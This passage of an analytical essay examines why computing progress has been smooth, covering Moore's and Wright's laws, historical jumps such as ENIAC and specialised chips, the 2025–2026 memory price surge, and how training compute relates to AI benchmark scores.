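The growth rate stayed about constant while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in their 2017 working paper that it fell 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the earnings of college graduates. Other ways of counting give a rise of 8 to 26 times. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research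 in 1971. If the records miss some early spending, all these increases are overestimates.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that research need not be judged against exponential growth. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first, and it is hardly surprising that it took more people. This is a fair objection to the word "productivity", but it does not change the finding that steady doubling took a large and growing effort.

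Smoothly growing budgets help to explain smooth progress, because only an enormous sudden change in budgets would cause a jump. Fitting ten extra years of progress into two years would mean six doublings instead of one. Under Bloom and colleagues' identity, in which the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers, that takes six times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues also consider a case in which researchers get in each other's way, so that output rises only with the ¾ power of their number. It would then take about eleven times as many.

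Progress would also slow gradually if research effort stopped growing. If research productivity kept falling by 6.8% a year and the number of researchers stayed constant, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four in about a decade. If research became harder with each doubling rather than each year, the same slowdown would take about fifteen years.

The cost of building chip factories has escalated in a similar way. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that this cost doubles about every four years. Tuomi puts it at $2 billion in 2002, and by 2015 it was about $14 billion, which is a doubling roughly every four and a half years. If a factory processes the same number of wafers while density doubles every two years, its cost per transistor still halves every four years. But its owner has to sell enough chips to earn back the outlay before the next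 generation arrives, which is a strong reason to take the generations one at a time. Rock's law is looser than Moore's, since factory costs seem to have levelled off for a time in the late 1990s. It also implies spending growth of 19% a year, and once sales grow more slowly than that, the industry can afford fewer new factories.

### Learning from production

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, as economists now call the general rule, needs no reference to time:

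c = a × Y^(−α)

Here c is the cost of one unit, Y is total output so far, a is a constant, and α measures how fast the cost falls as Y grows. Each doubling of Y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). A 25% fall per doubling means 2^(−α) = 0.75, so α is about 0.415.

Time enters when output grows exponentially. If production rises by a fraction g every year, cumulative output soon grows at the same rate, so Y(t) = Y₀ × (1 + g)^t. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

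c(t) = c₀ × (1 + g)^(−αt)

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 25%, steady exponential growth in output makes the cost fall exponentially with time, as in Moore's law. When output grows 50% a year, cumulative output doubles 0.585 times a year, so the cost falls by 1 − 0.75^0.585, or about 15% a year. At 10% growth, the same learning rate lowers the cost by only about 4% a year.

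Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years each. For each past year, they fitted the formula to the data up to then and compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The results were close because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the two laws then make nearly the same forecast. Devendra Sahal had suggested this explanation decades earlier. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts were usually off in the same direction and by similar amounts.

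The near-tie between Moore's law and Wright's law makes it hard to say whether manufacturers cut costs by learning from production. Suppose the cost of chips fell 15% a year for reasons unrelated to output, and each 1% fall in price raised the quantity sold by about 2.4%. Output would then grow 50% a year, and the data would fit Wright's law perfectly without any learning. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined the effects of time and cumulative output. It fitted the past well but forecast badly, because the two effects were indistinguishable in the data. Large falls in production would have been the best test, but their records contain few.

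The chip industry's history suggests that volume did matter. Tuomi recounts that Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Fairchild and later of Intel, sold early integrated circuits far below their manufacturing cost because he expected costs to fall. In the mid-1960s, customers wanted hundreds of new chip designs a week in batches of only 10 to 100, and between 1965 and 1968 makers failed to produce chips as complex as the trend allowed. Memory chips and microprocessors solved the problem because one design could sell in huge numbers. Tuomi credits much of the later growth to customers outside the industry. Calculators, minicomputers, the IBM PC and the internet each brought new demand as an older market filled up.

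Learning also limits how much a surge in output can speed up the fall in cost. When output grows 50% a year, total output to date is about three times the latest year's. If next year's output were three times the trend level, cost would fall 32% instead of 15%, putting it only a little over a year ahead of schedule. If output stayed level instead of growing, the next 25% fall in cost would take three years, and the next two falls of that size would take six and twelve years.

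### Which mechanisms would survive a shock

Averaging, learning and rising effort can operate in any large industry. Nagy and colleagues found the same form of curve for beer as for information technology, though beer improved more slowly. *From Sputnik to Starship* associates each 1% increase in the total payload sent into space with a 0.34% fall in launch cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling. But more effort does not guarantee fast progress. Research on crop yields rose between 3-fold and more than 25-fold after 1969, depending on the crop and the measure, while yields grew only about 1.5% a year.

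Two features are more specific to transistors. One is the long series of devices, most of which allowed a shrink. Until voltages stopped falling, these shrinks improved density, speed and energy use together. The other is the roadmap, through which all the major producers coordinate new manufacturing methods. Flamm knows of no other global high-technology industry that does this in such detail.

The mechanisms would respond to a sudden change in effort or demand at very different speeds. Averaging protects against bad luck with single improvements but not against a shock to all of them at once, such as a cut in every research budget. A shared schedule could also slip within one generation, because equipment makers will not finish machines that nobody has ordered. Learning and accumulated research would fade over years. None of the five mechanisms keeps prices steady in the short run. New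 factories take years to build, so when demand surges, buyers compete for a nearly fixed supply, and chip prices can rise while the technology keeps improving.

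## Sudden breaks in the computing record

Averaging, schedules and rising effort make a jump unlikely but don't rule one out. The broadest check for jumps is AI Impacts' study of 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans and explosives. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 15 had one of more than a century's. The researchers picked areas where they expected to find jumps, so these shares probably overstate how common jumps are in technology generally.

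Three of the 38 trends measure telecommunications performance, and none of them jumped. Two track bandwidth multiplied by the distance a link can carry it, one for all technologies from 1840 to 2015 and the other for optical fibre alone from 1975 to 2000. The third tracks the total bandwidth of cables under the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018. The Atlantic series covers the change from copper to fibre around 1980, and the fibre series covers the arrival of optical amplifiers, so a jump caused by a new technology could well have appeared in either.

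The published case studies include no trend for processors, memory or disks. The closest are chess programs and image recognition, which depend on software as well as hardware. Korzekwa's remark that hardware trends stay smooth was therefore an observation that the study did not test the way it tested trends in bridges and cotton gins.

It is also unclear how surprising it would be to find no large jumps in computing. On average, each trend in the study had 0.001 jumps a year that both exceeded a century of progress and clearly departed from a well-formed trend. At that rate, four computing trends followed for fifty years would have 0.2 such jumps in total, so finding none would mean little. But about 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind, so a series of 100 records would have only a one-in-four chance of containing none. The rate per data point is the better guide for a field that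 sets records often, because trends that go back thousands of years with few data points lower the yearly rate.

One information technology, the transatlantic telegraph, did produce a sudden jump. Messages had previously crossed the Atlantic by ship, and ships improved slowly. AI Impacts finds that the first cable, in 1858, put the speed of a short message about 2,085 years ahead of trend. It failed within weeks, and its replacement in 1866 made another jump of 1,335 years. But the 1858 cable needed about 16 hours to send 98 words, so a long document still travelled faster by sea. The telegraph greatly reduced latency for short messages but improved bandwidth far less, which may be why the same cables produced no jump in the bandwidth series.

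### How many years a leap is worth

The yearly growth rate of an exponential trend determines how easily anything can jump ahead of it. If a measure grows by a fraction g each year, it multiplies by (1 + g)ⁿ in n years. A leap that multiplies it by R is worth the number of years n for which (1 + g)ⁿ = R. Taking logarithms and subtracting the time that actually passed gives

years gained = ln R / ln(1 + g) − years elapsed

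This is the same as the earlier doubling-time formula, because the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). The table ignores elapsed time, so every jump looks slightly easier than it is.

| Yearly growth | Example | Worth of a tenfold leap | Leap needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | disk density, late 1990s | 3.3 years | 1,024-fold |
| 52% | processors, 1986–2003 | 5.5 years | 66-fold |
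| 40% | close to Moore's law | 6.8 years | 29-fold |
| 9% | processors since 2015 | 27 years | 2.4-fold |
| 5% | disk density, past decade (upper limit) | 47 years | 1.6-fold |
| 3% | a slow trend | 78 years | 1.3-fold |

AI Impacts measures an advance by the years of progress it represents at the previous rate. A processor ten times as fast as its rivals would have astonished the industry in 1995, but by this method it would have been a gain of about five years, too small to count as a jump. Progress in computing therefore looks smooth partly because of how it is measured. Now that the trends have slowed, a smaller advance can count as a jump. A disk with 1.6 times the density of the last record would have been routine in 1997 but would be a ten-year jump today.

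Counting in years is still useful because someone who plans by extending a trend wants to know how early a result arrived, and ten years is a long time in a fast-moving field. But it also produces false alarms on slow trends. If a historian overstates one record by 34%, the error equals ten years of progress on a 3% annual trend but less than a year on a 40% trend. Some of the gap between computing and bridges may therefore come from poor data on bridges.

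Transistor density passes a stricter test that does not depend on the choice of yardstick. No Intel process generation that Pillai lists cut transistor length by more than half, so none more than quadrupled density. At the pace of Moore's law, density quadruples in four years, and Intel's generations before 1990 were more than four years apart on average.

Latency would be a harder test of smooth progress in computing than density or bandwidth. The wait for the first bit from a memory module fell only about fivefold in 41 years, or roughly 4% a year. At that rate, a single design that cut the wait by a third would have been a jump of ten years' progress. AI Impacts did not examine memory latency, and the milestones in the standard textbook are too far apart to show whether such a jump occurred.

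### The first electronic computers

The strongest candidate for an upward jump in general-purpose calculation is a wartime break, before the invention of the transistor, that Nordhaus found in his measures of processing speed. Nagy and colleagues quote him as calling it "a major break in the trend", which may or may not include a sudden step.

Nagy and colleagues' analysis cannot show whether there was a step, because they fitted each series with two exponentials and required the second to start where the first ended. Their model could detect a change in growth rate but not a step. They do not treat the break dates as revolutions, and they quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell almost any story by choosing where to cut a trend into segments.

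Comparing individual machines suggests a sudden jump in computing speed in the mid-1940s. The Harvard Mark I of 1944, which used electromechanical relays and rotating shafts, did about three additions a second. ENIAC, completed in late 1945 with vacuum tubes, did about 5,000. At 40% growth a year, that increase would take 22 years, so ENIAC was about 20 years ahead of the trend. Pre-war progress was probably slower than 40% a year, which would make the jump larger. But two machines are too few to establish a break, since a faster relay machine or a special-purpose electronic machine might belong between them. Koh and Magee found no sudden break in their longer series, though it has many gaps.

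A change in growth rate alone could be counted as a jump. Suppose calculation speed grew 5% a year before the war and 50% a year afterwards, and the first record on the new trend came two years after the last one on the old. That record would be 2.25 times as fast, an improvement that would have taken 16.6 years at the old rate but took two. AI Impacts' method would count this as a jump of nearly 15 years. Whether the break was a jump or only a change in growth rate, it came more than a decade before the first integrated circuit, so Moore's law neither caused nor prevented it.

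### Chips built for one task

Since the 1960s, the largest leaps have come from chips designed for a single narrow job. Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), which went into its data centres in 2015, did little except multiply the large tables of numbers that neural networks use. In 2016 Google said it delivered about ten times better performance per watt for machine learning, and compared this to moving technology about seven years into the future. At 40% improvement a year, a tenfold gain equals about seven years of progress, which is short of a ten-year jump.

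Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the TPU ran the company's own neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of its time, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The gain in speed equals 8 to 10 years of progress at 40% a year, and the gain in efficiency equals 13 to 16 years if efficiency normally doubles every 2.6 years, as Koomey and Naffziger found. The TPU could therefore count as a jump in energy efficiency on this one task. But it calculated with 8-bit numbers, which the graphics chip in the comparison was not built to exploit, and few people had measured this task long enough to establish a trend.

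Bitcoin mining shows how much the record of progress depends on which machines it includes. Miners repeat one fixed calculation, called a hash, as fast as they can, and whether they make money depends on how much electricity this uses. According to rough figures published at the time by manufacturers and hobbyists, a good graphics card in 2010 computed about 2 million hashes per joule. Reconfigurable chips, which users can rewire for a task, reached about 20 million in 2011, and the first machines with purpose-built chips reached about 100 million in early 2013.

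The whole rise is 50-fold in three years, which is nearly 12 years ahead of the trend at a 2.6-year doubling time. Including the middle generation, the reconfigurable chips, splits the rise into a tenfold and a fivefold step, about eight and four years ahead of the trend. Neither step is large enough to count as a sudden break, but the rise would look like one if the middle generation were left out.

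Better transistors had little to do with the leap in Bitcoin mining efficiency, because the first purpose-built mining chips used a 110-nanometre process that was about a decade old. Engineers could have made them earlier, but before Bitcoin nobody would have paid for them. Over the next three years efficiency rose roughly another hundredfold, as makers moved from that old process to 16 nanometres and caught up with the rest of the industry. After that, mining chips could improve only about as fast as new processes and better circuits allowed. Specialisation gives each task one large gain, and most of that gain has already been made once the task runs on a purpose-built chip.

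These leaps barely show in wider measures, since a chip that only mines bitcoin doesn't make ordinary programs faster. The claim that computing never jumped is strongest for broad measures such as transistor density and weakest for narrow tasks where it suddenly became worthwhile to build specialized chips.

### Disk prices after the 2011 floods

AI Impacts' method detects only progress ahead of the trend, not sudden losses. Price-performance can also fall suddenly, because prices depend on factories and buyers as well as on technology.

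In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several hard-disk factories. The price of disk storage, which had been falling for decades, rose for a while and then levelled off, as MIRI recounts. Several computing companies had set their prices assuming that storage would keep getting cheaper, and some could not deliver at those prices.

MIRI attributes the slowdown to the flood. The flood explains the sudden rise in price but probably not the flat years that followed. Growth in disk density also slowed sharply after 2011, as magnetic grains neared their size limit, so manufacturers had less room to cut the cost per gigabyte once the factories were running again.

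### The memory price surge of 2025 and 2026

The recent rise in memory prices is much larger. Most memory is sold at contract prices, which manufacturers and large buyers negotiate monthly or quarterly. TrendForce forecasts these prices each quarter, and for two quarters in a row they rose faster than it had forecast. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected increase in DRAM prices for the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. A month later the expected increase was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the expected increase from 55–60% to 90–95%, and forecast that the price of DRAM for personal computers would at least double in three months.

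Flash prices rose fastest in the spring, when EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* reported a forecast increase of 70–75%. By July, TrendForce judged in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) that phone and computer makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, and it expected much smaller increases.

The table lists the latest forecast found for each quarter. Its last column converts the midpoint of each DRAM range into years of lost progress, assuming memory normally gets 20% cheaper a year. DDR4, a common type of memory, got cheaper at roughly that rate between 2022 and 2025.

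| Quarter | DRAM contract price | Flash contract price | Years of DRAM progress undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45% to 50% | no figure | 1.7 |
| Q1 2026 | +90% to 95% | +55% to 60% | 2.9 |
| Q2 2026 | +58% to 63% | +70% to 75% | 2.1 |
| Q3 2026 | +13% to 18% | +10% to 15% | 0.6 |
| Q4 2026 | +10% to 15% | +8% to 13% | 0.5 |

These forecasts compound to a fourfold price rise for DRAM and a rise of about 3.4-fold for flash over the four quarters of 2026. Actual sales provide a check on the forecasts. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, a factor of 5.5. It also cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, with about 4% more bits sold. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price per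 bit rose by a factor of about 4.5.

Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) reports a smaller rise, with the same kind of chip at about $52 in October 2026, a little over twice its price at the end of 2025. Much of the increase may have come before the new year, which would fit the steep revisions of late 2025. If so, a fourfold rise over the year to autumn 2026 is a cautious estimate.

### How AI demand raised both prices

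DRAM and flash prices rose together because the same customers wanted both and the same companies make both. Big cloud companies were buying servers to run AI models, and those servers need both DRAM, which serves as working memory, and solid-state drives, which store data on flash chips. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that DRAM was so profitable that manufacturers had converted part of their flash production to it, which reduced the supply of flash just as orders for drives surged.

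High-bandwidth memory made the shortage worse. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, cites a Micron executive's estimate that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its wafers to it, its output of ordinary memory falls by 10% and those wafers add back only about 3%, so total output drops by nearly 7%.

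By late 2026 the pressure had spread to ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter, even though its sales nearly doubled, because sales of conventional types grew faster. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which run much of their work on general-purpose servers with standard DDR5. Phone and computer makers were bidding against cloud companies for the same chips, and shipments of phones and computers each fell about 20%.

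TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory and flash would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending would rise 98% and 50% in those years. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by nearly 10% in 2027. Companies racing to build data centres seem unlikely to make such a cut, which suggests that the memory forecast was too high. In late November TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts for DRAM and flash, but still expected DRAM revenue to grow 69% and flash revenue 29%, according to 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

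The flash and DRAM markets have since begun to diverge. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reports that the price of the basic flash used in memory cards and USB sticks fell in November 2026 for the first time in 23 months, because customers facing short supply and high prices had switched to other kinds. The price of basic DRAM for computers rose to another record, but more slowly. Chinese cloud companies had cut their planned orders for server memory and drives. North American companies took up most of the freed DRAM but not all of the drives, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

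TrendForce now expects flash contract prices to stay level or fall by up to 5% in early 2027, and DRAM prices not to fall until early 2028. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the firm expects DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and at most 5% a quarter in the second half. TrendForce's forecasts missed by a wide margin in late 2025, so the predicted direction of prices deserves more trust than the predicted dates.

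### Years of progress lost

The formula for a leap forward also works in reverse. If a price normally falls by a fraction d each year, a rise by a factor of R undoes

years undone = ln R / −ln(1 − d)

If a price has been falling 20% a year, a fourfold rise undoes about 6.2 years of decline (ln 4 / −ln 0.8). The price should also have fallen during the year of the rise, so a buyer ends up a little over seven years behind the old trend. The 5.5-fold rise in the price of the DDR5 chip undoes 7.7 years and leaves its buyers between eight and nine years behind.

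The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. If memory normally got 10% cheaper a year, the fourfold price rise would undo 13 years of price declines, and at 30% a year it would undo just under four. The surge is therefore close to a ten-year jump in the wrong direction, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it passes that threshold. No single quarter comes near ten years. The worst, the first quarter of 2026, undid about three years of declines.

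An old memory chip, the 8-gigabit DDR4, cost more than nine times as much in October 2026 as in June 2016, before adjusting for inflation. Its price rose from $2.90, when the price tracker DRAMeXchange began following it, to $27.50, according to Eastmoney's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026). This increase overstates the general trend because the leading manufacturers are cutting production of DDR4 and smaller Taiwanese firms have not filled the gap.

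### Higher prices for the same chips

This does not mean that memory technology got worse. The DDR4 chip that cost $27.50 in October still holds eight gigabits and reads them just as fast. Manufacturers shipped slightly more bits than a year earlier, and Samsung earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter. This suggests that margins widened, rather than that chips suddenly cost more to make. Flash also kept improving. TrendForce expects the supply of flash bits to grow 25–30% in 2027, partly because denser chips yield more bits from the same factories.

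The two kinds of measure still affect each other. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that computer makers were fitting smaller drives to mainstream models to hold down costs. Buyers of these laptops get less storage than last year's models offered, even though the best available chip has improved. High profits may eventually pay for research and factories, but Deloitte, as cited by Rojas, does not expect much new capacity before 2029 or 2030.

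A chart of record performances, such as those of Nagy and colleagues, would hide most of this, because a chip that costs four times as much as last year's sets no record for price-performance. The surge would appear as a gap of several years without a new point. If prices peaked at four times their old level and then fell 20% a year, the next record would come about six years after the peak. That record would not show up as a jump, because the method subtracts the years since the previous record. The gap could be shorter, since in past cycles memory prices have often fallen much faster than 20% a year once new factories opened.

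## From computing power to AI capability

A model's training compute is the total number of calculations used to train it. Until about 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated it for 123 milestone systems. The magazine Discover reports that they found a doubling every 17 to 29 months between 1959 and 2010, or 33% to 63% growth a year. Researchers could get most of that growth then by replacing their computer with a newer one at the same price. From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled every four to nine months.

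The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won a well-known contest in 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ calculations to train. xAI's language model Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many, and was the largest known training run when Epoch AI compiled its summary. If the only source of growth had been price-performance, improving at 35% to 49% a year, training computation would have increased 50- to 160-fold over those 13 years.

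### Spending, price-performance and training time

The training compute of one run is a product of three factors:

training compute = value of the chips × calculations per second per dollar × training time

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's study of the longest runs. Growth in the value of the chips must account for the rest, about 2.4-fold a year (5 / (1.49 × 1.4)). Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its yearly factor divided by the logarithm of 5.

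| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips used | 2.4× | 54% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 25% |
| Training time | 1.4× | 21% |

Better hardware therefore explains about a quarter of the growth, or about a fifth if price-performance improves at the longer-run rate of 35% a year. This split agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, since using chips worth 2.4 times as much for 1.4 times as long costs about 3.4 times as much.

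Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 into physical quantities, with similar results. The number of chips rose 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold, so faster chips accounted for about 27% of the growth. Chip speed has risen faster than price-performance because newer chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing speed.

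Moore's law's direct contribution is less than a quarter. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the gains in chip speed partly to designs specialised for AI, as well as to rising transistor counts and better manufacturing. But the log-share method also leaves out the effect of chip prices on spending. A run on $100 million worth of chips would have needed about $9 billion worth at the price-performance of fifteen years earlier, and hardly anyone would have paid for it. Cheaper chips made the extra spending worthwhile, just as faster processors made faster disks worth buying.

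Training time will probably stop growing first. A developer who wants the best possible model on a fixed date can start early with today's chips and methods, or wait and start with better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that ends on that date achieves useful training in proportion to

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when the run length T equals 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of methods and price-performance. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. That makes g about 1.4 and the best run length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends the largest runs will reach this limit around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. Unless developers then add chips faster, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

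### New chips and the capacity to run agents

The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, it had grown about sixfold. Price-performance gains of 49% a year account for about 44% of the 2.5-fold growth, a much larger share than for the largest training runs. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in volume.

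The price-performance trend is smooth only over several years. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures are based on list specifications and end in December 2025, before most of the memory price surge.

Epoch AI estimated in November that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw calculation capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The two figures differ because the agent index, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Agent capacity per unit of raw arithmetic therefore rose by about 77%, which suggests that the newest chips eased some of the memory bottleneck that had been tightening for decades. A single figure for agents is necessarily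 rough, because agents differ substantially in how much memory and bandwidth they need per calculation, depending on the task and the model's design (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026).

### Computing power and results in many fields

Computing power has improved results well outside AI. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied five areas, including weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding. According to MIT News, computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these areas. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in computing power improves three-day forecasts by a third of a degree. Forecasters have increased their computing power about a trillionfold over the years, or twelve tenfold steps, which at that rate would improve forecasts by about four degrees. Under Moore's law, each tenfold step takes between six and seven years, so exponential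 growth in computing power produced slow, steady gains.

Thompson's argument for causation draws on evidence beyond these two rising trends. Weather agencies test whether a longer calculation improves the forecast before they buy a computer fast enough to finish it in time. When the US weather agency NOAA installed a bigger computer, its forecasts immediately improved sharply. This also shows that a single user who buys computing power in large, occasional purchases can progress in steps even when the supply grows smoothly.

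In AI the corresponding regularity is a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its training compute C:

error ∝ C^(−b)

A language model's error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports that b is about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and a fivefold increase, one year's growth at the current pace, lowers it by about 8%. Researchers can measure this relation by training models of many sizes and changing little else, which gives much better evidence of cause than a correlation between two historical trends. But this relation describes only the loss, not how useful the model is to people.

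Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, also count the researchers. In their model, research output depends on computing resources K and researchers L:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

In the formula, A stands for everything else. The exponents come from the fact that staff pay makes up about 80% of the value research organisations add. If K doubles every two years, its contribution alone doubles output every ten, which is how fast AI papers and patents grew. An index of benchmark results doubled in 2.5 to 3 years, which fits the formula only if AI's computing resources grew much faster than computing as a whole. They probably did, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If K doubled every six months, output would double every 2.5 years. It is easy to fit a formula closely to series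 that rise steadily, but these exponents were not chosen to fit the history.

### One common factor across benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. If more computing power improves AI capability in general, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on most others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. It warns that these figures depend on which models are included, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

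Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single factor captures about half of the variation across benchmarks, with positive weights on all the main ones. A second, much weaker factor is high for models that are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it.

The single factor has two possible explanations. One underlying ability may govern performance on unrelated tasks, so that improving it helps with all of them. Alternatively, developers may pay to improve each skill separately, and the skills improve together because customers want them all. Similarly, computing trends may have moved together because of a single physical input or a growing economy. The Claude factor is weak evidence for separate investment in each skill, because Anthropic's focus on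 coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. If that explanation is right, benchmarks would keep rising together only while developers kept investing in all the skills they measure.

Changes in the pace of AI progress test its link to computing power more sharply than correlations do. Epoch AI finds that its combined capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete. Growth in this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Training compute showed no similar change, and growth in chip supply had just slowed. The likely cause is the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which developers train by rewarding successful attempts. This shows that the pace of AI progress can change when the trend in training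 compute doesn't, but not that computing power stopped mattering, because reasoning models use more of it when they answer.

### How steady growth produces steep rises in scores

Suppose a model's chance of solving a typical task in some benchmark is 1%, and the odds of success (successes per failure) grow tenfold every six months. The score then goes from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% over two years. Nothing sudden happened to the odds, yet the score rose by more than 80 points in the middle year. This S-shaped pattern is the logistic curve:

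score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is now the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its steepness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted this curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used neither dates nor training compute, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose almost linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year. Training compute grew exponentially over the same period, so capability rose roughly with its logarithm, though better methods also contributed. Scores on a single benchmark can therefore follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

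The steepness depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. When they are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can soon solve most. The table compares three benchmarks by how long the odds took to grow tenfold. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard math problems, and the Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, so its odds are adjusted for guessing.

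| Benchmark | Start | End | Time for odds to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 5 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 9 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 35%, July 2023 | 87%, July 2025 | 16 months |

The GPQA scores come from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports the mathematics result, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved. The freelance scores come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) and Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the problems in the first version of Tier 4. Counting only the sound problems would raise the starting score to about 8%, which barely changes how steep the increase is.

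Testing an S-curve takes at least three points, because some logistic curve passes through any two. The freelance index has a third point, GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by September 2026 and stands at about 21% in Anthropic's table. Up to then, the odds had grown tenfold in about eleven months. At that rate, the step from 21% to 41.3% would have taken four to five months. It took about two, so it came two or three months early. Measured in percentage points, the same step came ten months early, so the choice of scale alone can make an advance look almost four times as sudden.

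The S-curve also makes it hard to predict when scores will rise. Ho and colleagues note that a new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when every model scores near zero, and they think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Even someone who knew the exact trend in computing power could not have predicted in July 2025, from a score of 5%, when scores on Tier 4 would rise steeply.

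### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

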